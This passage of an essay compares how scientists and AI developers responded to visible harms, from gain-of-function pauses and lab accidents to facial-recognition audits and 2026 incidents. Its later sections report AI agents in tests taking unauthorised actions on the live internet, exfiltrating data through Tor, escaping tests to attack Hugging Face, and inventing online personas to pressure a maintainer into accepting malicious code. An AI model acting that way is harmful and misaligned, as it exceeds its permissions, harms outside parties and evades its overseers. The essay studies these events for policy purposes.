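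At least one researcher seems to have become more cautious. In 2018 Wilson published a warning that very high doses of a different virus, then being used in new trials, had caused severe reactions in monkeys and piglets. He also resigned as an adviser to a company planning such a trial. But this warning still concerned patients in trials, the kind of people who had already been hurt. The new rules did not address more distant worries, such as genetic changes that children would inherit.

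### Bird flu in ferrets

In late 2011, a US government advisory board reviewed two unpublished papers on H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan had altered it so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use as stand-ins for people. Epstein (2025) recounts in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the board asked the journals to remove details that could help someone misuse the work. People began to call such experiments *gain-of-function research*, although the term also covers many harmless changes to an organism.

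On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced that they would stop this kind of work for 60 days. They partly modelled the announcement on the recombinant DNA moratorium, according to *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012), from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre in Minnesota. But they were less troubled by their experiments than Berg had been by his. In their letter, they assured the public that the work was safe and said they needed time to explain its benefits. Fouchier said "It's a pity that it has come to this" and acknowledged that they were worried the government might step in.

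The researchers extended the pause after a World Health Organization meeting recommended it. By October the three scientists who had initiated it, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka, were ready to end it. In *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended*, they argued that scientists could not judge the danger of a natural H5N1 pandemic without more experiments. The advisory board had meanwhile reversed its position and supported publication of both papers, one by 12 votes to 6.

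In January 2013 all 39 original signers, and one more, declared the pause over. They wrote in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2013) that the benefits outweighed the risks, but asked scientists to wait in countries that had not yet set their rules, including the United States. The pause gave governments time to write such rules, but there is little sign that it changed the signers' minds about the research.

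### The laboratory accidents of 2014

A year later, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main American public-health agency, accidentally contaminated a sample of mild bird-flu virus with the same virus, H5N1. CDC's *Report on the Inadvertent Cross-Contamination and Shipment of a Laboratory Specimen* (2014) reconstructs the accident from door records and interviews. On 17 January 2014, a scientist needed to handle the mild virus, clean the cabinet, and then handle H5N1. The procedure would have taken at least 90 minutes, but the scientist was hurrying to a noon meeting and left 51 minutes after opening the freezer.

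In March the CDC sent the sample to a government poultry laboratory, where chickens died unexpectedly. The poultry laboratory told the CDC team about the mistake on 23 May, but the CDC's leaders did not hear of it until 9 July. The team's leader had thought it did not need to be reported, because the virus had never left a high-security laboratory. No one is known to have been exposed.

In June another CDC laboratory sent out anthrax samples that it believed were dead, then found signs that they might be alive. It offered antibiotics to 81 staff. None fell ill, and Frieden, then the agency's director, said in *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident* that the chance anyone had been exposed was very small. Then staff at an NIH site found old vials labelled as smallpox in a storeroom.

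In a joint statement on 14 July, the 18 scientists and other experts of the Cambridge Working Group (2014) argued that if the best laboratories made such mistakes, an accident with a newly created, highly contagious virus could start an outbreak that nobody could stop. They wanted scientists to curtail such experiments until someone had properly compared the risks with the benefits.

This is very nearly the same argument as the grounding claim. It is also sound, because the group feared the same kind of failure as in the accidents, a dangerous virus getting past the precautions, but with a worse virus. None of the accidents had involved an artificially enhanced virus, as Epstein points out, but a hurried scientist could mix up an enhanced one just as easily.

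Later that year two of the group's members, Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, estimated the risk of a laboratory accident starting a pandemic. They multiplied a rate of 2 accidental infections a year for every 1,000 high-security laboratories by a 5–60% chance that an infected worker would start a wide outbreak. This gives each laboratory a chance of about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 of starting a pandemic each year. Fouchier replied that figures from other laboratories did not apply to his, which had far better precautions, and calculated that such an accident would be expected less than once in billions of years. People are likely to learn much less from a small accident if they think their own laboratory is unlike the one where it happened.

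The group's members were already worried before the accidents. Several had been discussing the danger since 2012, and the group had been planning its meeting for weeks, according to CIDRAP's *Experts call for risk-benefit talks on lab-modified pathogens*. Another group, Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, responded by arguing in a petition that researchers could do this work safely.

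In *Disparate foundations of scientists' policy positions on contentious biomedical research*, Edelmann, Moody and Light (2017) matched 378 people who had signed one petition or the other with 19,257 of their papers. Signers who specialised in virology or immunology were much more likely to defend the research. Signers who opposed it came from a wider range of fields, and having past co-authors who opposed it predicted their position better than their own field did. Edelmann and colleagues suggest that virologists trust laboratory precautions because they know them well. Virologists may also value the work more highly, although few of the signers did such experiments themselves. The study covers only people who signed, and it can't show whether co-authors persuaded each other. But presumably nearly all of the signers had heard about the accidents, and they still divided largely by speciality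 and past co-authorship.

### The government steps in

The accidents had a clearer effect on the research's funders. In October 2014 the U.S. government stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or contagious in mammals. It cited that year's accidents as its reason for reassessing the risks and benefits (U.S. Government, 2014). The NIH initially identified 18 projects that might be affected. Work under government contracts had to stop, while researchers with grants were asked to pause voluntarily. The decision surprised many researchers, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*.

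Earlier accidents had not had this effect. In 2006 CDC laboratories mistakenly sent out live anthrax and live botulism bacteria, and Frieden told Congress that the agency had fixed the individual problems without dealing with the wider pattern. The agency may have been falsely reassured, as often happens after near misses. By 2014, however, there had been a public argument about the ferret experiments, and critics had a proposal ready, like the organised experts in Birkland's account of disasters. Three embarrassments within weeks were also harder to dismiss than one. It seems likely that fear of an engineered pandemic made these accidents look more important, and that the accidents also made the fear more urgent.

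The government expected its review to take about a year, but the pause lasted until December 2017, when the health department introduced a new system for approving such work. The department reviewed only four projects under that system in seven years. In a survey that Epstein cites, biosafety staff reported in 63 of 361 responses that their institutions did work that might create enhanced pandemic viruses. Either many of them misunderstood the definition or most of this research escaped review.

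Then suspicion that COVID-19 had come from a laboratory in Wuhan, which nobody has proved or ruled out, turned gain-of-function research into a political fight. In May 2025, one day before an updated policy on this research was due to take effect, the White House ordered a replacement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) now prohibits federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The American Society for Microbiology warns that this could weaken the response to outbreaks, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*.

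This somewhat weakens the example Nate Soares used in 2022, when he argued that even a pandemic had not led governments to ban these experiments. But the American ban came more than six years after the pandemic began, and it covers only government-funded research.

### Whether anyone has to be hurt

| | Harm so far | Who knew | What researchers did | Who pushed them | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
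| Atomic bomb | None in June 1945; two cities by August | Project insiders, then everyone | Advised against a surprise attack, then campaigned for civilian and international control | Mostly themselves | Civilian control did; international control never began |
| Recombinant DNA | None known | Biologists, then the public | Stopped some experiments, then took precautions | Colleagues, with legislators and lawyers in the background | Yes, in a looser form |
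| Gene therapy | A death, and hundreds of unreported events | Trial staff, then the public | Sent in late reports and accepted closer monitoring | Regulators and the press | Partly |
| Virus pause of 2012 | None | Flu researchers and officials, then the public | Stopped for a year | Themselves, to calm critics and forestall the government | No |
| Virus pause of 2014 | Accidents, with no known illness | Laboratory staff, then the public | Stopped or paused funded projects | The government | Until 2017; a wider funding ban came in 2026 |

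Scientists can evidently act before a technology they fear has hurt anyone, as they did with the Franck Report, the 1974 moratorium and the 2012 pause. In each case experts could describe in some detail how the danger would arise, and so could the people who first worried about the ozone hole.

Visible harms seem to have mattered more to regulators and funders, who could make reluctant researchers comply, than to researchers. Gelsinger's death led the authorities to enforce a rule that researchers had been ignoring, and the accidents of 2014 led the government to stop paying for experiments that their defenders still thought were safe. The pattern is tentative, since it rests on so few cases. Hiroshima doesn't fit it neatly, because the scientists themselves became more active after the bombing.

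The cases give less support to the idea that a small harm teaches researchers to fear a larger one. The scientists who made that connection after Hiroshima and in 2014 were led by people who already feared the larger danger. The harm helped them persuade others, which is valuable but is not the effect Baum hoped for.

Changes also tended to last longer when funders or laws required them. The biologists' moratorium lasted about seven months and the flu researchers' 2012 pause lasted a year, while the NIH rules that followed Asilomar have lasted half a century. The American government could impose the 2014 pause so quickly because it was paying for the research. It would need a new law to stop privately funded virus experiments in the same way, and private companies also pay for most of the research on the most capable AI systems. For now, a pause by an AI company is therefore more like the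 2012 pause, which ended when the researchers decided to end it.

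## What AI researchers do when shown the harms of their field

Suppose an engineer who works on face-matching software reads about Angela Lipps's six months in jail. She may then be able to think of more ways her own product could hurt someone. She may write in her next project plan that she will test for false matches, or she may delay the release until she has run the tests. Only the delay would do much for the next person in Lipps's position, and even that has little to do with losing control of a more capable system.

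Most studies of AI researchers measure awareness, which a questionnaire can do quickly. Fewer examine what researchers plan to do, and very few examine what they later do.

### Reading about incidents

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports of cases where AI caused or nearly caused harm. Its founders modelled it on the American database of air accidents, and by 2023 it held over 2,000 reports on more than 400 incidents. One reason to keep such a list is that developers repeat each other's mistakes. Google's software tagged Black people as gorillas in 2015, and six years later Meta's software labelled Black men in videos as primates.

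*The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness* (Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari, 2023) describes a trial of the database in a graduate class about AI and society. In an 80-minute session, each student looked through ten incidents, chose one and worked out who was responsible and who was harmed. Teams of four then searched for an incident missing from the database and submitted a report on it. Thirty students answered questionnaires before the session and within three days after it. Two-thirds of them said the exercise had made them more motivated to take the course, and none said it had made them less motivated. After the session, more students than before chose safety or accountability as the most urgent value in AI, and fewer chose fairness, privacy or transparency.

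The study had no comparison group, the students had all chosen a course on this subject, and two of the three researchers helped to teach it. Even if the shift was real, Feffer and colleagues suspect it reflected the database's contents, which included many self-driving car crashes and few serious penalties for anyone responsible. A list full of wrongful arrests might have made the same students more concerned about fairness. They seem to have become more concerned about the kind of harm they had just read about, which is what we'd expect if concern doesn't transfer from one kind of harm to another.

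Prior knowledge may also have mattered. Of the ten students with some earlier training in AI ethics, five chose accountability after the exercise, compared with one of the twenty with none. The difference could be chance with numbers this small, but it resembles the finding that people connect a storm to climate change only if they already have that explanation.

*Farsight* is a tool that appears beside the window where a developer writes instructions for a language model. It shows news reports of related AI incidents, along with possible uses and harms generated by a language model. *Farsight* (2024) describes a randomised test on 42 Google staff, half of them software engineers. Participants first listed the harms that an email summariser might cause. Each then used the full tool, a lighter version or a written guide, and finally listed the harms of an article summariser without help.

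People who used the full tool came up with 2.4 more harms than they had at the start, and those who used the lighter version came up with 3.0 more. The written guide made no real difference. Seven raters, who didn't know which tool anyone had used, judged the new harms about as likely and as severe as the old ones. But the raters hardly agreed with each other, so their ratings are weak evidence.

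At first, most participants looked for technical faults, such as a wrong summary. After the training, more of them thought about who would use the product and who else it might affect. This is close to the habit Baum hoped researchers would acquire, but the final test came straight after the training, and nobody checked later whether the habit lasted.

It is doubtful that the real incidents produced this effect. Both versions of the tool combined them with hypothetical harms generated by the language model, and participants rated the incident reports lower than the other features. Some said the reports had little to do with their own product or took too long to read. One participant said that seeing so many harms would make them reconsider whether to keep building the feature. Another felt anxious and disappointed because there was so little they could do about the harms.

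### Good intentions and research plans

In *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at North American research universities, nine of whom worked mainly in AI or related areas. All 20 said it was important to consider the unintended consequences of their work, but none did this as a regular part of their research. They considered consequences when prompted by a grant application, an ethics board or a conference.

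They gave several reasons. They knew of no standard method for anticipating consequences, and their careers depended on publishing quickly. Some assumed that well-intentioned work was unlikely to do harm. Others relied on their university's ethics board, but American boards exist to protect study participants, and under federal rules they should not consider a project's wider effects on society.

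Problems in their own work influenced the researchers more. Eighteen said at least one of their projects had unintended consequences, and 13 described how this had changed their later decisions. Some altered the project or brought in an expert, and three gave up a project or an idea. One changed her research topic after reading comments on Reddit about her work. But another, who had helped make spying easier for the National Security Agency, accepted this because it was more or less what the agency was paying for.

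These are people's own accounts of why they changed, so they may be self-flattering. If they are accurate, researchers learn more from one embarrassing project of their own than from years of news about other people's. That would be a problem for the grounding claim, because nobody can experience a catastrophe first-hand in time to prevent it.

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required every paper to discuss its possible effects on society, good and bad. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine et al., 2021) analysed the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers. They averaged 169 words. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, for example by saying that the requirement did not apply to them. The share was 25% for theory papers and 1% for papers on the social side of machine learning. Positive words were more common in the statements than negative ones.

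Nanayakkara and colleagues (2021) read 300 of the statements closely for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*. Efficiency came up in 30% of them, bias in 24%, privacy in 19% and effects on work in 6%. Many authors treated efficiency as a good thing without saying who would benefit. Some listed only benefits, and a few said their work had no negative effects.

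OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the language model from which the first version of ChatGPT descended, had by far the longest statement, at 4,337 words. The statement discussed misuse, bias and energy use, and OpenAI went on to build much more capable models. So even a thoughtful statement may leave the research unchanged. Authors usually write it after finishing the work, when the wording is easier to change than the research.

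The conference dropped the separate statement in 2021 and replaced it with a checklist, which authors still have to fill in. According to the copy in *FormCoach* (2025), answering "no" to a question is not generally a reason for rejection. *MLE Agents* (2026), a paper about AI agents that do machine-learning engineering by themselves, answers "no" when asked whether it discusses both good and bad effects on society. It explains that it describes the gains in productivity but does not discuss risks such as badly specified rewards and unsafe changes to models in comparable detail. One paper can't show how common this is, but the checklist allowed *MLE Agents* to name risks close to the ones behind the July 2026 intrusions without discussing them as fully as the benefits.

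In 2021, Michael Bernstein and colleagues described a more forceful approach at Stanford University. Researchers who won money from one of the university's AI funding programmes could not receive it until they had written down their project's risks to society, proposed ways to reduce them and gone through a panel review. The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. In a survey afterwards, 58% of the researchers said the process had influenced the design of their project.

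This change is still self-reported, and people may have wanted to be polite about a process their university was running. But the review happens before the work starts, when a design is easy to alter, and funding depends on it. Researchers pay more attention to a risk when a funder requires them to, as has happened in virology and gene therapy.

### Companies that critics named

The best evidence about how researchers act comes from facial analysis. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, which tested how well commercial software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii could identify a person's sex from a photograph. They used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from Africa and Europe. The products misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

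Raji and Buolamwini (2019) then repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* and added two companies that *Gender Shades* had not covered, Amazon and Kairos. The table shows how often each product misclassified darker-skinned women.

| Company | Named in *Gender Shades*? | Error in the original test | Error in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
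| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months. Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, were making about as many mistakes as the named companies' old versions had. This looks very much like an effect of being named, although it isn't proof. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos earlier, so they may have improved too, from an even worse start. The named companies also knew which test they had failed, so they could prepare for it.

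A later test, *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020), shows how narrow the improvement was. It compared products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on photographs of 80 celebrities. Earlier tests had embarrassed Microsoft and Amazon over sex classification, and on that task the gap in accuracy between their best and worst groups had shrunk to half a percentage point or less. At Clarifai, which no one had publicly tested, the gap was 19 points. But when the same products estimated people's ages, the gap was about 29 points at both Microsoft and Amazon, and accuracy was again lowest for darker-skinned women.

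Age is harder to guess than sex, which may explain some of the gap. Still, this is the closest thing to a test of whether developers apply what they learn from one harm to another, and the result is discouraging. Two companies with strong reasons to worry about bias reduced it in the task critics had measured but left a large amount in a related task. If they did not apply the lesson from guessing sex to guessing age within one product, there is little reason to think developers would apply the lesson of biased software to the risk of an AI takeover.

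Public criticism has also led companies to withdraw a product or a feature. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) reports that Twitter stopped using its automatic cropping software for most image previews after users complained that it favoured white faces, and outside researchers and the company's own staff confirmed it. Twitter gave up little, since it could simply show the whole picture. Companies made larger concessions in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, when IBM gave up general-purpose facial recognition and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling theirs to American police forces. The three companies had known about the errors for a year or more, so the protests probably explain the timing better than the tests do, although the tests gave the protesters something specific to ask for.

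### Researchers who refused

In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for which Google was building software to analyse drone video. About a dozen resigned. That June, Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract and published principles that included a promise not to develop AI for weapons.

The employees objected to what the military might do with Google's software and could not point to anyone it had already harmed, so their protest was more like the Franck Report than the reaction to Jesse Gelsinger's death. The protest worked because Google needed people who were hard to replace. It had less effect outside Google, since the Pentagon carried on with other contractors. In February 2025, Google also dropped its promise about weapons.

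Joseph Redmon created YOLO, a widely used program that finds and labels objects in images almost instantly. In a 2018 paper on its third version, he and Ali Farhadi asked what people would do with such software. In February 2020, Redmon announced that he had stopped doing computer vision research because he could no longer ignore its military uses and the threat to privacy. Other researchers kept developing YOLO. They released a fourth version two months later, and many more have followed.

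Redmon responded to present harms as proponents of the grounding claim hope researchers will. He saw what his work was being used for and gave up a career he loved, but his departure barely slowed the field. Someone who leaves an AI company over future risk, as Jacob Coxon did in September 2026, faces the same problem unless the departure persuades people who stay.

### From present harms to future risk

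Nobody seems to have run an experiment on AI researchers that involved showing some of them a present harm and then asking about extinction. Vael Gates and Collin Burns came closest in 2022, with a small pilot study of which writings about AI safety appeal to AI researchers. They asked 28 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences to read or watch several introductions to AI safety and rate how much they liked, agreed with and learned from each one.

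Steinhardt's *More Is Different for AI* did best with the researchers. It starts from the behaviour of existing systems and only then turns to thought experiments. Cotra's essay on why advanced AI might be hard to control and Joe Carlsmith's long philosophical report on AI systems that seek power did worst. In general, the researchers preferred technical pieces by people in their own field.

This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to start from current systems. But Steinhardt's examples are mostly of models gaining unexpected abilities, and hardly involve people like Lipps. The study measured what researchers thought of the texts, not whether the texts changed their minds. And 28 people are too few to tell us much about the order in the middle of the list.

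Surveys appear to conflict on how seriously AI researchers take existential risk. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024 what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). But in a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, half of those who answered one question put the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, at 5% or more. Kestin and Soares note that the average was 16.2%.

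Each side has criticised the other's method. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, argued in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking for a probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that her survey had a response rate of 15% and the newer one about 4%. O'Donovan and colleagues give the newer survey's rate as 7.6%, but that counts everyone who opened it, and the answers they analysed came from 4.3% of the people they invited. With rates this low, either survey could be missing a large group with different views.

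But the two results are compatible, because one survey roughly measured what researchers worry about most, and the other collected their probability estimates. A researcher can think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still name misinformation as her main worry, much as voters who expect extinction may leave AI out of their top two issues.

Despite years of publicity about biased software, only 4.5% of researchers in the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues named bias as their main worry. Another 4.0% named alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems do what people want and stay under human control. If nobody gave both answers, existential risk and control together come to 7%, the same as jobs. To test transfer, we would want to know whether researchers who worry about bias are more or less likely than others to fear losing control, but a question that asks for only one worry can't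 show that.

Researchers' median estimate of the probability of extinction has also been stable, at 5% in both the 2022 round of Grace's survey and the later one. ChatGPT, with its invented facts and fake citations, and the public warnings of 2023 came between the two rounds. These events may not have changed the typical researcher's mind. But 5% is also a convenient answer for anyone who means "unlikely, but I can't rule it out", so the median could hide large changes in individual estimates.

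*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports three rounds of questions to 272 AI experts in late 2025, provides slight evidence of the same thing. The experts rated 24 risks, from familiar harms to catastrophic ones, and judged every one more than 5% likely to have catastrophic outcomes. Their five most severe risks for the next five years included false information as well as dangerous capabilities and weapons, so they did not divide neatly into presentists and futurists. All of these surveys took place before July 2026, so they are a useful baseline. If someone asked AI researchers the open question again, a rise in the 4.0% who named alignment and control would be some evidence that the intrusions had changed their priorities.

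### Laboratories after July 2026

The intrusions of July 2026 were a better test of the grounding claim than any biased product, because they were themselves failures of control. They changed what some laboratories did. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own past test runs and found break-ins that it had missed for up to three months. The makers of age-guessing software had not responded to another company's failure by checking their own work for the same fault.

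The evidence from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is more mixed. AISI is a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, so its staff already knew that such models can be dangerous. On 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure, it began a cybersecurity test of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with the models' usual safeguards off and a connection to the internet. In 122 runs, it found 19 instances in which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet. "It happened again," the programmer Willison (2026) wrote when the results came out. In the worst instance, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people online to pressure the project's maintainer.

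On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began to review the agent's activity within minutes, declared a security incident and stopped all related tests, whereas OpenAI's staff had let their test continue after the June alarm. AISI may have reacted faster because of the news from OpenAI, or it may just have had better procedures. But it still gave capable agents an open connection in the same week as the news. The institute called the episode "a serious security incident", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, although it knew of no harm to anyone.

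By 5 August the institute had also published a technical paper on the incident, which Willison quotes, so other laboratories could learn from the mistake about a week after the tests stopped. AISI and Anthropic both reacted to failures of control much as the grounding claim would predict. But both organisations existed partly to study such failures, so their reactions are weak evidence about researchers who had ignored the subject. There is no comparable sign yet that those researchers have taken it up because of what happened in July.

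### Anthropic's delay

These responses required fairly little sacrifice, but one from Anthropic required more. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy. It also moved more than 100 technical staff from making models more capable to alignment and related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

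Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, and that "we undertook it proactively, to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If we take this at face value, the delay is like the biologists' moratorium of 1974, in which researchers acted on a danger they could foresee. It would then be evidence that developers can take future risk seriously without a present harm prompting them.

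The denial rules out an incident as the trigger for this delay, but the summer's break-ins may still have changed Anthropic's standard for what is safe enough. The stated reasons fit those incidents only in part. A model attacking strangers would explain wanting better alignment, but it doesn't as readily explain wanting better protection of the weights, since none of the July agents is known to have stolen any weights.

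Anthropic also had an interest in how the decision looked. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company had gone public on 19 November, in a share sale that raised $81 billion. A newly listed company would rather attribute a delay to high standards than to a scare. But misleading investors about a security incident could get it into serious legal trouble, so the denial is more likely to be literally true. The delay also put Anthropic at a real disadvantage. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

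Public pressure is a plausible rival explanation. Ortutay writes that calls for a slowdown had grown in recent months because of models that seemed to evade human instructions. If so, the incidents did affect Anthropic, but through the public and the press. The difficulty with this explanation is that Amodei was among those calling for a slowdown. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the November essay as the second part of a September essay in which he asked the whole industry to slow down. After saying that publicly, he would have looked foolish if his own company had changed nothing.

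The law explains less. Amodei was asking for rules that would stop companies from training or releasing models above certain levels of capability without matching safeguards, which suggests that no such rule already required him to act. He may have wanted to shape the rules before someone else wrote them, as the biologists at Asilomar did, and a rule that binds every company would also keep Anthropic from falling behind alone. The threat of lawsuits from grieving parents is a good explanation for safer companion chatbots, but it doesn't explain a delay in training well, because a model that doesn't exist yet hasn't injured anyone.

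The remaining factor is the researchers' own view of what their models can do. OpenAI gave its next model's abilities as one reason for tightening its controls after July. Amodei called this the "most treacherous stretch of the journey", which refers more to where the technology is heading than to anything that has gone wrong. People who work with unreleased models every day see them months before anyone else, and may find them more alarming than any incident report.

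It is hard to tell whether the incidents or growing capabilities caused the change. If the incidents did, companies whose agents broke into other people's systems should have done more than the others. If growing capabilities did, the companies with the strongest models should have done more, whether or not anything had gone wrong. But OpenAI and Anthropic had both the incidents and some of the strongest models, partly because it takes a capable agent to break into another company. Raji and Buolamwini could compare the companies that *Gender Shades* had named with two that it hadn't. A fair comparison for 2026 would need a company with equally capable models and no known break-ins, and even that company might have had break-ins it didn't look hard enough to find.

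## Whether attention to present harms takes attention from future risks

Even though people's time is limited, the distraction claim is true only if the hours, money or newspaper space that one risk gains would otherwise have gone to the other. The staff Anthropic moved to alignment work in November 2026 had been making models more capable, so people in Angela Lipps's position lost nothing by the move.

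### Future risk as a distraction from present harms

Four critics of large language models replied within days to the open letter of March 2023. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with some of the letter's requests, such as marking synthetic images so that people can recognise them, but thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" had overshadowed these requests. They objected that the letter dealt with none of the harms already under way, such as worker exploitation, data theft, the spread of fake media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws that would make companies document their training data and answer for what their products do.

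They also argued that describing AI as a mind with aims of its own shifts blame from companies to machines. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," they wrote. This seems to me a better argument than the one about attention, and it applies well to the July 2026 headlines that blamed a rogue model rather than OpenAI for the Hugging Face intrusion. Still, a person can fear losing control of AI and also hold OpenAI responsible.

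After the heads of the main AI companies signed the statement on extinction that May, Emily Bender, a linguist and one of the four critics, went further. She accused "AI bros" of shouting about a monster to distract everyone from data theft, energy use and bias (Goudarzi, 2023, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*). This charge about motives is more plausible for executives with products to sell than for Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google.

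In June the journal *Nature* took a similar position in an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It argued that talk of doomsday suits technology companies and hinders regulation of the harms AI already causes. Price and Connelly (2023) report in *Nature and the Machines* that the editorial concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

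*Nature* did not show that the warnings had led anyone to regulate a present harm less, but Blake Richards and three other AI researchers explained how this could happen in an essay in the magazine Noema. They argued that people and institutions have limited attention, and that people take cues from each other about what deserves it, so a whole society can end up focused on one topic. This is plausible, but it doesn't establish which topics would get less attention. A newspaper that gives a page to extinction through AI might cut coverage of wrongful arrests, or of something unrelated to AI, such as football.

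### The size of the possible loss

Some people who fear extinction think that attention to present harms is the distraction. Their simplest argument is about scale. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2013 that humanity's future could contain at least 10^16 lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or one in 100 million, would then save 100 million lives on average:

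10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8

Nothing that anyone could do about face recognition comes close to this.

People can make the same argument without counting future generations. With about 8 billion people alive, a $10 million project that lowered the chance of extinction by one in 10 million would save 800 lives on average. The same money spent on checking face matches might keep ten people out of jail. But the comparison depends almost entirely on how much the project lowers the chance of extinction, which nobody can measure. If it lowers the chance by only one in 100 billion, it saves 0.08 of a life on average, and checking face matches is the better use of the money. The size of the possible loss is a good reason to look for projects that would reduce the risk, but it does not show that any particular project would do so.

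*Nature and the Machines*, by Price and Connelly, makes a more modest argument from scale. It criticises *Nature* for failing to consider the consequences of being wrong. Dismissing the risk of extinction could be fatal to everyone if the journal is wrong, whereas worrying about it needlessly would waste some effort. This argument needs some evidence that the danger is real, since otherwise it would apply equally to an alien invasion. There is more such evidence for AI now than there was in 2023.

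Even if the argument from scale is correct, it shows only that future risk deserves more effort than it gets. The resources for that could come from almost anywhere, including the money companies spend on making AI more capable, which far exceeds the budgets of civil rights groups.

### Laws that leave the larger danger alone

A more practical worry, which Trippenbach and colleagues share, is that anger about present harms will produce laws that do nothing about controlling advanced systems. People may then feel that the government has dealt with AI.

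The measures of 2025 and 2026 give this worry some support:

| Measure | What it does about present harms | What it does about losing control of AI |
|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act (May 2025) | Makes websites remove intimate images, including AI fakes, within 48 hours of a valid request | Nothing |
| Pause on new data centres in St. Charles, Missouri (August 2025) | Protects residents worried about their water | Almost nothing, since companies can build elsewhere |
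| EU rules for the most capable general-purpose models (from August 2025) | Make developers report serious incidents, including some violations of people's rights | Make developers assess and reduce the largest risks |
| California's law on frontier AI (September 2025) | Very little | Makes large developers publish their safety plans and protects staff who report dangers |
| California's law on companion chatbots (October 2025) | Requires a procedure for suicidal users and reminders for children to take breaks | Almost nothing |

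The three measures that address a specific present grievance do little or nothing about loss of control. Data-centre limits are a partial exception, because companies would have less computing power to train models if enough places adopted them, though one city alone could not have that effect. The limits also give developers no new reason to monitor what their agents do.

A law can fit a danger poorly without distracting from other dangers. California's legislature passed laws on frontier AI and companion chatbots in the same session, and the governor signed the first on 29 September 2025 and the second two weeks later. Neither the death of Sewell Setzer nor the fear of catastrophe kept legislators from addressing the other concern.

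President Trump's executive order of December 2025 better supports the worry about distraction. It directed officials to propose a federal law that would override many state AI laws but not those on child safety and data centres. People who cared only about those two issues had little reason to object. A government can therefore satisfy people who are angry about present harms while it tries to remove rules on advanced systems, so campaigners can't assume that this anger will build support for those rules.

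Some remedies address both present harms and future risks. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argue that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. A law could, for example, require companies to tell a regulator within three days whenever an AI system gets into a computer without permission, including the company's own computers. Under such a law, OpenAI would have had to report some of its agents' escapes weeks before the agents attacked Hugging Face. That would have benefited Hugging Face, and it might also have benefited people who fear a worse escape.

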